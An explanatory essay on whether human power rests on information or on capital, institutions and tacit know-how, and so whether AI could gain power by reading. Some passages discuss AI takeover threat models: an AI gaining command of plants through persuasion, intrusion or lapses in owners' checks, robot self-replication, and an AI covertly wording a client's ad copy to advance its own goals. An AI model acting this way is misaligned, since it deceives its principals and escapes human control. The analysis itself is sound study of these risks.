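# Is civilization's power in its factories, institutions and supply chains, or in information?

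## What does it mean to say that civilization's power is capital rather than information?

Developers train large language models to predict text, using a large part of what people have written. Some researchers and executives expect successors to these models to become powerful in the world. One reason they give is that human power rests on accumulated knowledge, which a model can take in by reading. Critics answer that much of an industrial society's power comes from capital in a broad sense, including factories, machine tools, trained workers, courts and supply chains, which a model cannot acquire by reading. The answer affects how quickly advanced AI could change the economy and how much such a system would depend on the people who run the economy now.

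### The argument from culture

In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a 2022 essay on whether AI threatens human survival, Katja Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from another continent. Bob is no cleverer than Alice, but he benefits from what many generations worked out and passed on.

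Other writers put the same weight on learning from others. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* describes this capacity as arguably the secret of human evolutionary success, and *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) credits language with most of what people know beyond their own experience. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes generative AI as mechanized tradition.

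Put together, the argument is short. People dominate other species because culture accumulates, writing holds much of that culture, and language models train on the writing, so the models inherit the source of human power. The last step is the disputed one. The objection to it goes like this:

1. Human power does come from accumulation over generations, and individual brains explain little of it.
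2. Machines, buildings, working skill and institutions accumulate too, alongside the writing.
3. Reading gives a system the writing, part of the skill and none of the machines.
4. New machines take a long time to build, and the existing ones have owners.
5. A system that had absorbed everything ever written would therefore hold only a fraction of civilization's power until it built capital or gained command of some.

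"Capital rather than information" is imprecise, because a factory is full of information. Grace points out that a factory's owner can use its builders' intellectual work without being able to explain any of it. The serious version of the objection concerns information that exists in working equipment and trained habits, where no one can get it by reading.

### A ballpoint pen

Ballpoint pens show the pieces separately. Qiu Zhiming, president of one of the largest pen makers, said on a state television programme that Chinese firms supplied 80 percent of the world market in 2015, according to Marketplace's *Why can't China make a good ballpoint pen?* (2015). But they imported the steel ball and its casing, and Qiu said that only Switzerland had a machine precise enough to make the best tips. Caixin Global's *China Steelmaker Finally Puts the Ball in Ballpoint Pen* (2017) put Chinese output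 at around 38 billion pens a year. The makers imported more than 1,000 tons of special steel for the sockets, the tiny cups that hold the ball.

Taiyuan Iron & Steel, a large state-owned steelmaker, needed five years of trial and error to find the right mix of alloys and form it into wire 2.3 millimetres thick, the South China Morning Post reported. *The write stuff* (Yang and Sun, 2017) quotes a senior engineer there, Wang Huimian, on the need for an exact proportion of trace elements. The breakthrough came at the end of 2014 from a seemingly trivial change. According to Xinhua (2017), the team cut the additives into small, thin pieces instead of using the usual lumps, and the pieces reacted better with the steel. The first pen tips made in China followed in June 2016.

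Chinese engineers could have bought and cut open as many foreign tips as they liked. Having the object did not give them the ability to make it. (A thousand tons a year is also a very small order for a big steelmaker, so lack of commercial interest may account for some of the delay.)

| Term | Meaning | In the pen |
|---|---|---|
| Physical capital | Durable produced things that people use to make other things: machines, buildings, power lines, roads | Taiyuan's furnaces; the Swiss tip-making machine |
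| Human capital | The skills and health that make people productive | The training of the metallurgists and machine operators |
| Codified knowledge | Knowledge in words, drawings, formulas or data that others can read | A written list of alloy proportions |
| Tacit knowledge | Knowledge that people use but have not put into words, or cannot | A furnace worker's sense that a melt is going wrong |
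| Know-how | The working ability to make something, whether one person or a team holds it | What Taiyuan had in 2016 and had lacked five years before |
| Institutions | The rules of a society and the bodies that enforce them | The quality authority that approved Taiyuan's sockets; contract law |
| Supply chain | The firms, and the transport between them, that take a product from raw material to buyer | Mine, steelmaker, tip maker, pen maker, shop |

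Tacit knowledge can become codified. Taiyuan's engineers had to discover the useful shape of the additives, and now anyone can read about it in a news story, although few readers could make the steel.

### Three claims inside one objection

The objection bundles together three claims that need different evidence.

The *transfer claim* is that much productive know-how cannot be learned from text. The claim would be in doubt if a team or an AI system that had the documents, but no contact with experienced makers, got a difficult product right in about the time those makers would take. Taiyuan's five years fit the claim only loosely, because some of what the company lacked may have been written down in a Swiss or Japanese competitor's files. A secret recipe is codified knowledge that outsiders cannot read. A model trained on public text lacks both secret and tacit knowledge, but licensing or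 stealing the documents would supply only the secret knowledge. Because the claim is only about text, a machine that learned steelmaking by practising it would not refute the claim, but would make it much less important.

The *time claim* is that physical capital takes years to build, however much the builder knows. We can test it by measuring lead time, the time from ordering or approving something to having it in use, including any waiting. About eighteen months passed between Taiyuan's breakthrough and the first tips, though some of that time was probably spent on further learning. The claim would fail if very capable builders cut the lead time of a mine or a power station from years to weeks.

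A related point concerns experiments. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models an agent that faces a pool of untested ideas, of which a fraction r would work. With probability β the agent picks the best idea, and otherwise it picks at random. The chance that its next test succeeds is then

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r.

If one idea in ten works, each test succeeds with probability 0.91 for a clever agent with β = 0.9 and 0.19 for a plodding one with β = 0.1, so the clever agent reaches its next success 4.8 times sooner on average. As good ideas become rarer, this ratio rises towards a limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9. In this model, intelligence reduces the number of failed tests but doesn't shorten each test. In the simulations, an agent that always chose best needed 902 units of time when tests were slow and 9.4 when each test ran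 a hundred times faster. These results show what follows if experiments are slow, but Luuk assumes the fixed test time, so they are no evidence that experiments must stay slow. They also don't cover construction work such as pouring a foundation, which isn't a test.

The remaining claim is the *control claim*, that people own, staff and govern existing capital, so knowing how it works does not give command of it. Taken literally, this is hard to deny, since expertise in steel does not put someone in charge of Taiyuan. Evidence can settle how hard it is to turn knowledge into command. The claim would offer little comfort if purchase, persuasion, intrusion or a lapse in the owners' checks gave AI systems lasting command of plants or organizations faster than people could withdraw it.

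Any of the three claims can hold while another fails. A model might contain everything known about pen steel, but production would still have to wait for a furnace, so the time claim would hold and the transfer claim would not. Robots might build steelworks in a month but produce bad steel for years. Someone who knows no metallurgy can get steel made by giving orders to people who do. Luuk writes an agent's competence as IKC + KC + C, where I, K and C score its intelligence, knowledge and control from 0 to 1. Competence is therefore zero without control, but an agent with control still has some competence even if its intelligence and knowledge are zero. Luuk uses this to account for rulers of ordinary ability who inherit an autocratic state and do enormous harm with it. The formula is a way to keep track of these factors, and Luuk does not present it as a measured law.

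### Who makes the objection

In Soft Machines' *AI and the manufacturing firm of the future*, the physicist Richard Jones writes that the knowledge needed to build an advanced factory is not on the internet, so nobody can get it by asking a commercial language model. Engineers who have built and run such a factory carry much of it in their heads. The machines produce more of it as they run, and Jones expects successful manufacturers to capture that data and train their own models on it.

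Jones's example is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the world's most powerful chips. Its plants are highly automated, but it still employs 84,000 people, more than 80 percent of them graduates. It spends over $23 billion a year on new plant and equipment and $6 billion on research. Its suppliers include the Dutch firm ASML, whose machines cost hundreds of millions of dollars each and depend on lasers from Trumpf and optics from Zeiss. TSMC also protects much of its process knowledge as trade secrets, which it tracks systematically. It can only track secrets that somebody has described, though, so part of what outsiders lack must be codified information.

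The journalist Timothy B. Lee reached a similar position in 2023 in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. Chess has simple rules and both players can see the whole board, so more computing power reliably improves play. Lee argues that most important work depends at least as much on knowledge, and that existing knowledge runs out. A physics student who reaches the frontier after 20 textbooks will not become superhuman by reading 180 more. Further progress takes trial and error in the physical world, as when Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for a light bulb filament. That work is slow and requires help from other people, who will want to know what they are helping with.

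Lee then draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planning would fail because economic knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Rocket companies know about rockets and chip companies know about chips, so Lee expects many specialized AI systems, with no single one in charge. Armies and arms makers are unlikely to share what they know with a rogue system seeking weapons. Lee's essay combines the transfer claim with much of the control claim. It also predicts that AI performance on many tasks will level off near the human frontier, which the objection does not need. Luuk explicitly makes an exception for mathematics, where reasoning alone can take a system beyond the textbooks.

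Lee put the point about trial and error to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* imagined an AI system taking over the world with nanotechnology. Bostrom granted the difficulty but thought a smarter designer could avoid much of it by choosing structures that tolerate uncertainty, the way Lego bricks click into place without measurement. Pen steel offers little support for this idea because it requires exact proportions, although a designer who could not make the steel might have invented the felt tip instead.

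Grace also argues that one system somewhat smarter than any person would still be far from matching a society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted mathematician.

However, arguments from physical constraint are rare in at least one large sample of public debate. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They catalogued 38 mechanisms that optimists rely on when discussing existential risk. One of these, that the necessary computing infrastructure takes years to build, came from two speakers. One speaker argued that the Earth lacks the energy and materials for a runaway AI, and another argued that AI could not sustain itself without human infrastructure. The two sides disagreed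 mostly about causes and forecasts and seldom about present facts, and the same is true of the three claims here.

### Two replies

One reply is that capable agents could rebuild the capital quickly. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, supposes that people make the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way". The robots then run the entire supply chain, from mines and trucks to factories, and build more robots, chip plants and data centres. Altman doesn't estimate how fast this loop would grow, saying only that progress would "obviously be quite different". He also names intelligence and energy as the fundamental limits on human progress, a view that gives capital little weight as a separate obstacle.

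Jones finds the picture unimaginative. Nobody automates a chemical plant by having a humanoid open the valves, and the robots that carry silicon wafers around a chip factory run on wheels. If Altman means only that automation makes capital goods cheaper, Jones says, the process is old and has little to do with language models. Much of this objection is to the robots' humanoid form, but the loop would work as well with wheeled robots, provided the machines could do every job in it.

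Rebuilding answers the time claim, because a slow start matters less and less if each generation of machines enlarges the workforce that builds the next. It answers the transfer claim only if the robots can also learn steelmaking by doing it. It avoids part of the control claim, since a system that builds its own factories doesn't need to take over anyone else's. But the first million robots, the land and the ore would all come from an economy that people govern. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama presses the objection on political and institutional grounds.

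The other reply is that AI systems could direct the capital that already exists, with people doing the physical work on their instructions. This directly disputes the control claim, and if it succeeds, the transfer and time claims become much weaker. Taiyuan, for example, already has the furnaces and engineers who know the recipe. Most people already rely on physical work done by others. Grace describes a person's own labour as buying a small share of what society can do, and Bob could not make a pen either.

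Grace doubts that AI systems would get the same terms. Employers don't need to pay them wages, their owners would probably collect what they earn, and people may choose not to grant them the rights that trade and politics require. AI systems could still have some influence. Grace's example is a system that writes advertising copy to its client's requirements but words it to also advance its own goals slightly.

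## Why do written instructions often fail to pass on a technical skill?

The transfer claim rests on the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist, introduced this idea, and *Personal Knowledge* (1958) is its classic statement. One of Polanyi's examples is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to tip steers into the fall, and for a given lean, the curve must be tighter at lower speeds, with its curvature inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and nobody learns to ride by memorizing it.

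Sociologists later looked for tacit knowledge in laboratories, where they could record who managed to copy a device and how those people had learned to do it.

### Copying a laser

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 but, because of military secrecy, did not announce it until 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Money and machinery were a small part of the problem, so the case tests whether the skill could be passed on, little affected by the time needed to build the equipment.

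In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and then interviewed people at five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Nobody Collins spoke to had made the laser work from written sources alone, though several people had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken part in an exchange of staff. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

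Secrecy was part of the problem. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done the work, but never enough for someone else to do it. Some hosts answered visitors' questions truthfully but did not volunteer what the visitors hadn't thought to ask.

The builders also did not know which features of their own lasers mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A group that tried to follow the equations could not make the electrodes. Another British group filed the shape roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

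In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained one fault that defeated people who worked from papers. The physics goes like this:

1. The laser needs an electrical discharge spread evenly through the gas. At atmospheric pressure the current tends to collapse into an arc, a single hot spark.
2. Designers prevent the arc by making the pulse too short for one to form. A capacitor, which stores electric charge, releases it suddenly across two electrodes.
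3. The wire between the capacitor and the electrode has inductance, which opposes sudden changes in current and increases with the wire's length. The discharge time is proportional to √(LC), where L is the inductance of the circuit and C the capacitance, so four times the inductance doubles the length of the pulse.
4. A circuit diagram shows the wire as a line and gives no length for it. Someone working from the diagram naturally puts the heavy capacitor on the bench and runs a long lead up to the top electrode.
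5. The pulse is then too slow, and the device on the bench looks like a laser but does not work as one.

Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the top electrode. But the written instruction "keep this lead short" would also have been enough. The failures show that the papers left out something essential, but they don't show that no paper could have included it.

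The quality of the papers is also hard to judge. In 2021 Collins recalled that the journals had very good information, but some of the scientists interviewed for the 1974 study called the early articles more misleading than helpful. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to build from it first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances. Collins published before anyone knew how that attempt would turn out.

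### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) describes a second case, in which secrecy plays a smaller part. Collins followed it partly by watching the work at Glasgow University. The quality factor, Q, of a material measures how slowly it stops ringing after a blow. It equals πfτ, where f is the frequency and τ is the time the vibration takes to fade to 37 percent of its starting size. For about twenty years, physicists at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. At a Q of 400 million, τ is about 53 minutes for a small test crystal vibrating 40,000 times a second. Designers of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of such a material, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q in sapphire above about 50 million.

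The experimenters hang a crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, make it vibrate with an electric field and use a laser to track how the vibration fades. Energy leaks through the thread, the clamp and the remaining air, so a badly hung crystal gives a falsely low reading. Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow group tried twenty ways of hanging a Russian crystal but never got a reading above 20 million. Checkhov then looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was a poor one. In June 1999, after another week with Checkhov, the group got a reading above 100 million. One member later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

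Checkhov used a very short thread of fine Chinese silk, where the Glasgow group had used longer suspensions of steel piano wire. He pumped the chamber for half as long, because a rougher vacuum was good enough for trial runs. He sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group began recording in their notebooks whose grease was on which thread, since some people's skin was too dry. The group's leader told Collins that they learned patience most of all. They had been taking a morning of similar low readings as the true value, while Checkhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days.

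Some of this was already in print. A book by the Moscow physicists mentioned that a fatty film, such as pork fat, is important where the thread touches the crystal. It also showed a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily take the drawing for a schematic.

Collins attributes at least some of the twenty-year delay to missing tacit knowledge. Distrust probably explains some of the rest, because Western physicists knew little about Russian laboratories and suspected that the crystals might be special. Replication was also possible without personal contact. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication using tungsten wire.

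### Unwritten and unwritable

Collins's definition of tacit knowledge adds that scientists can pass it on by personal contact. He divides it into five kinds.

| Collins's term | Why a reader misses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert holds it back, or the journal has no room for it | Laser builders who answered questions but volunteered nothing |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't see that a newcomer needs telling, and the newcomer doesn't know what to ask | The short thread in the sapphire measurement |
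| Ostensive | People can point to it or demonstrate it, but words, diagrams and photographs do not convey it | How much grease on the thread is enough |
| Unrecognized | The expert does it without knowing that it matters | A transformer whose inductance, unnoticed at the time, made one group's laser work |
| Uncognized or uncognizable | People do it without knowing how | Forming acceptable sentences in one's native language |

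Most of the knowledge on this list is unwritten but could be written down. Concealed knowledge, such as a secret recipe, may already be on paper. Good questions can draw out what an expert has not thought to mention. Unrecognized knowledge can be written down once somebody works out why a habit matters. Collins (2000), the working-paper version of the sapphire study, gives the example of Stradivarius's varnish. Stradivarius passed it on to apprentices, but researchers had only just recognized its importance when the paper was written.

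Words can't convey ostensive knowledge, but a video or a measurement of the grease's weight might. As for the last kind, philosophers disagree about whether any ability is permanently beyond explanation, and Collins found that this kind played no major part in the sapphire case.

The two studies give little support to the strong claim that text could never carry the missing know-how, and more to the weaker claim that existing records leave much of it out. Collins also expects written records to keep falling short, because for a time nobody fully understands a new experiment, and unwritten skills can disappear when people stop practising them. One modest remedy he suggests is for scientists to report how many attempts a result took, so that others know how long to persist.

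### A randomized trial with language models

Unlike a journal article, a language model can answer a reader's questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps people do unfamiliar laboratory work. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no teacher and only the written protocols they found themselves. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

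The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks, which represent the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group did, as did five in the other group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task.

| Task, in general terms | Internet plus AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
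| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group completed the full sequence at 0.79 times the other group's rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a large harm or a large benefit. No difference on a single task was statistically significant in the full sample, although the one for cell growing nearly was (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the fact and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. It seems likely that AI gave a modest benefit and unlikely that it gave a very large one.

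Most forecasters had expected higher success rates. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast for the full sequence was 12 percent with the internet alone and 27 percent with AI. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent.

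Models had looked far more useful for biology problems that people solve entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on such problems from about 5 percent to over 17 percent (odds ratio 4.16, interval 2.63 to 6.87).

Transcripts from the trial point to wrong advice, as well as tacit knowledge, as a cause of the difference. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the DNA task, which begins with a choice of materials and method that needs no manual skill. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 members of the AI group as requesting the right materials, but notebooks showed that only 29 used the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. The models had often given wrong advice, which is a failure of codified knowledge, and Rodriguez and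 colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. Still, 17 of the 29 people who had the correct plan failed to carry it out.

The design has other limits. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, and they simplified some tasks. Many participants used the models poorly or little, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. A co-author of the trial notes in a post for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that such a trial measures what a model can do together with how well people use it.

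The trial's most important omission for testing the transfer claim is a group with an experienced teacher, so it cannot show how much a mentor would have added. Both groups had text and video, and both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits Collins's point about demonstration. But the trial also provides some evidence against the claim, because more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher. Researchers had expected this task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor.

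*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) draws on the experience of scientists at the biosecurity organization SecureBio to estimate how long such skills take to learn. It gives days for basic manual techniques with supervision, weeks for the same techniques without it, and years for diagnosing failures that no document covers. These are practitioners' estimates, but they suggest that “tacit knowledge” covers skills too different to form one barrier.

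No hands-on repeat with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters expected 7 percent of an AI group to finish in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030. They made those forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues published their findings about wrong advice.

### Could a machine learn by trial, as the inventors did?

The first person to build a device has no earlier builder to visit. The Canadian team made the original laser by trial and error, despite written and verbal assurances that the principle could not work. Collins concedes that another laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything. A British laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. An AI agent with cameras, sensors and a supply of materials might also work by trial and error, and so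 never need the details that written instructions leave out.

Such an agent would have an advantage over the inventors because it would already know from the literature that success is possible. A physicist told Collins that lining up a helium–neon laser takes so much patience that nobody would believe it could work unless they already knew it did. Machines could also make more attempts. Collins illustrates his proposal for reporting difficulty with an imaginary result that took 165 runs of about a day each, spread over seventeen months. Ten sets of apparatus running in parallel would finish those runs in under three weeks, though they would save less time if each result had to guide the next attempt.

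The sapphire measurement suits this approach well. Every run gives a value for Q, and because nearly all errors lower that value, a high one is trustworthy. A camera could record the band of grease on the crystal, and software could relate the band's width to Q without anyone having to describe the right amount of grease in words. Trial and error is much harder when nobody knows what a successful result would be. Collins found this problem in early gravitational-wave research, where physicists disagreed about whether a working detector should be detecting anything.

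The choice of the next experiment matters too, as in Luuk's model of an agent that picks among untested ideas. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real decision points in biology laboratories and asked each to commit to a next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge, but they had trouble seeing which part of it mattered, much like the Glasgow physicists with the drawing of the short thread. However, the criteria came from what each laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but reasonable experiment.

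Published papers may be poor preparation for laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a test built on raw laboratory data in November 2026, noted that images selected for papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. An agent that ran its own experiments would also see the ones that failed.

The Active Site trial did not test any of this, because its models could only advise and a novice had to carry out every instruction. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes systems in which software proposes an experiment, an automated laboratory runs it, and the results shape the next proposal.

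*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a working example, AutoDNA, built by scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its agents turn a plain-language request into a plan and coordinate the instruments that carry it out. In one demonstration, they stored a digital message in DNA and read it back. The person making the request needs little bench skill, because the equipment and its builders supply much of it. People also prepared the reagents, restocked supplies, interpreted some results and dealt with a few equipment failures. The demonstrations did not involve living cells, so they don't show whether the system could do the task that most of Active Site's novices learned in eight weeks.

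## What happens when an industry keeps its documents but stops practising?

Collins expected unwritten skills to disappear once people stopped using them. Industries that shut down a production line, keep some records and later try to restart it provide a test of this. Official or first-hand accounts cover two American cases well: the F-1 rocket engine and a classified material called Fogbank. Nuclear plant construction is a third, messier case.

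### The F-1 engine

Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon and last flew in 1973. According to The Space Review's *Thunder in a bottle*, a complete set of the rocket's blueprints never existed, despite a popular story that NASA lost them. The contractors kept much of the documentation at their own sites, did not share it with each other, and had to preserve it only if their contracts required it. The tooling, some of it big enough to hold fuel tanks ten metres across, was scrapped.

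The engine fared better because NASA thought it might want to use it again. According to *A mighty thunderous silence*, by the space historian Dwayne Day, the engine's maker, Rocketdyne, compiled 20 volumes on the parts and their assembly. The company also taped interviews with the people who had designed and built the engine, asking which parts were hard to make and what tricks they had learned. Few industries have tried so hard to record their know-how before closing. Several complete engines also stayed in storage.

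In 1992 Rocketdyne estimated that restarting production of a slightly more powerful version of the F-1 engine would cost $315 million in 1991 dollars, including $100 million for test engines. That was about 18 percent of the $1.77 billion, in the same dollars, spent on the original eight-year development. The estimate apparently left out the special test stands. It also relied on experienced people, as the company had identified 248 current employees who had worked on the F-1 and 76 available retirees, so it doesn't show what rebuilding the engine from documents alone would cost. NASA dropped the plan before anyone could test the estimate.

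Twenty years later, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center took apart surviving F-1 engines, partly to train younger staff. They had the old drawings and data packages, as SpaceRef's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F-1 Engine Gas Generator* (2013) describes, but the drawings did not fully match the engine. *NASA achieves precise 3D reconstruction of the Apollo F‑1 engine*, by 3D Systems, the company whose software the team used, mentions incomplete blueprints, more than 400 major parts, and a worry about reassembling the engine correctly. The team scanned each part and in four months had a digital model of the engine as workers had actually built it.

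The engineers then refurbished one engine's gas generator, which drives the fuel pumps, and fired it 11 times, according to the Associated Press' *NASA testing vintage engine from Apollo 11 rocket*. NASA's *F-1 Engine at the Marshall Center* adds that modern instruments recorded data that nobody had collected in the 1960s. So people who had never worked on the F-1 could understand and run an original part, and in some respects measure it better than its makers had, but they did not try to manufacture one.

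They did not want to, either. Skilled welders had assembled much of the original engine by hand. A team led by the engineering company Dynetics, which included Rocketdyne, designed a successor that cut one major section from 5,600 parts to 40 and eliminated the hand welding. This counts against the transfer claim, because losing an unwritten skill does little harm if a newer method makes it unnecessary. But NASA ended the studies before anyone built the new engine, and building it might well have required new unwritten skills.

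### Fogbank

Fogbank is a material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry. Its purpose and composition are secret. The plant that made it closed in the 1990s, and workers dismantled everything except a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

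*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the agency had kept few records of the process from the 1980s and that almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. Staff had to reconstruct the process from the records that existed, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory article quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. Unlike the F-1, then, Fogbank is a case of sparse records as well as lost practice.

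NNSA saw the danger early, but none of its precautions went to plan. It had intended to open a new plant in time for two years of relearning, to practise in the pilot plant while builders worked on the new one, and to consider a substitute that would be easier to make.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | NNSA drops the substitute |
| 2000–2003 | Staff practise in the pilot plant until the money goes to other programmes; some work resumes in 2004 |
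| March 2005 | Planned opening of the new plant, which starts about a year late |
| March 2007 | Staff find problems in the final batches; NNSA begins a crash effort and returns to the substitute |
| September 2007 | NNSA misses its date for the first refurbished warhead |
| Spring 2008 | Successful production of Fogbank begins |
| September 2008 | NNSA completes the first refurbished warhead |

*Chasing Fogbank* (Desmond, 2016) traces the fault to modern cleaning processes, which removed an impurity that the old process had depended on without its makers knowing. In Collins's terms this was unrecognized knowledge. Better records would not have contained it, and the retired staff might not have been able to help either. But if people who had never stopped making Fogbank had changed the cleaning and the next batch had failed, they would have known where to look.

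GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Only $22 million of that went to fixing production. Another $23 million went to the substitute, and $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant on standby and its technicians in practice while they had nothing to assemble. The total was about 2 percent of the $3.1 billion NNSA then expected the whole refurbishment to cost.

It is less clear how much of the delay came from lost know-how. GAO mainly blamed poor management, and noted that the plant opened late by almost exactly as long as the warhead was delayed. That makes Fogbank look like evidence for the time claim, but the plant still opened roughly eighteen months before the first warhead was due. That would probably have been enough time for a team that already knew how to make the material, but not for one that needed two years to relearn it.

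NNSA denied having lost the knowledge of how to make FOGBANK, in answers to common questions reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It described the trouble as normal for any complex new production line, made worse by retirements, and called the new material at least as good as the old. An agency under criticism from auditors would prefer that version, but there were also reasons to exaggerate the loss. *Curating the Stockpile*, by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that favours eventual disarmament, points out that the episode had been used to argue for designing new warheads, and concludes that the problem had needed only a little emphasis on production.

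### Nuclear construction after a long gap

The Fogbank plant was also the first new manufacturing facility at its Tennessee site in 30 years, and GAO thought this lack of recent construction experience made trouble more likely. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and calibrate the instruments. It disagreed with NNSA about how to apply the safety rules, and late in the project NNSA told it to meet stricter ones, which meant installing earthquake-resistant equipment. So the people who managed, built and approved nuclear facilities were out of practice, as well as those who made the material.

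The same thing happened on a larger scale in commercial nuclear power, though the causes are harder to separate. American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for about three decades after the late 1970s. The two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. *The Long March of Process*, an American Affairs review of Brian Potter's book on industrial efficiency, says America now lacks the workforce to deliver nuclear power at scale.

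But Vogtle's reactors were a new design, not an attempt to repeat something from old documents. Work started before the detailed drawings were finished, and Westinghouse, their designer, went bankrupt in 2017. Power plants also have long lead times where builders are in good practice. Lost skill very likely contributed to the overrun, but nobody can tell from the total how much.

### Keeping know-how in use

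The technology analyst Dan Wang, in *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)*, explains such losses by dividing technology into tools, explicit instructions, and process knowledge, which is the know-how of an experienced workforce. Someone with a fine kitchen and a detailed recipe will still cook badly without practice. Wang regards tools and patents as by-products of this know-how, so a country that has them but lacks the know-how may be unable to produce more.

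Wang thinks a working community keeps process knowledge alive, as engineers learn from production and older workers teach younger ones. He borrows the phrase "communities of engineering practice" from the economist Brad DeLong. When factories close, the community scatters and fewer young people enter the trade, which weakens the community further. Separating design from production also does damage, because designers stop hearing what goes wrong on the factory floor. Wang suspects that the United States makes few advanced industrial robots because its engineers have too little contact with the factories that would use them.

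His most striking example is the Ise Grand Shrine in Japan. For some 1,200 years, its caretakers have pulled the wooden building down every 20 years and rebuilt it, so each generation learns the work by doing it alongside the previous one. Ise shows that regular practice can preserve a skill for a very long time, but not that the practice was necessary, since there is no second shrine whose caretakers relied on drawings.

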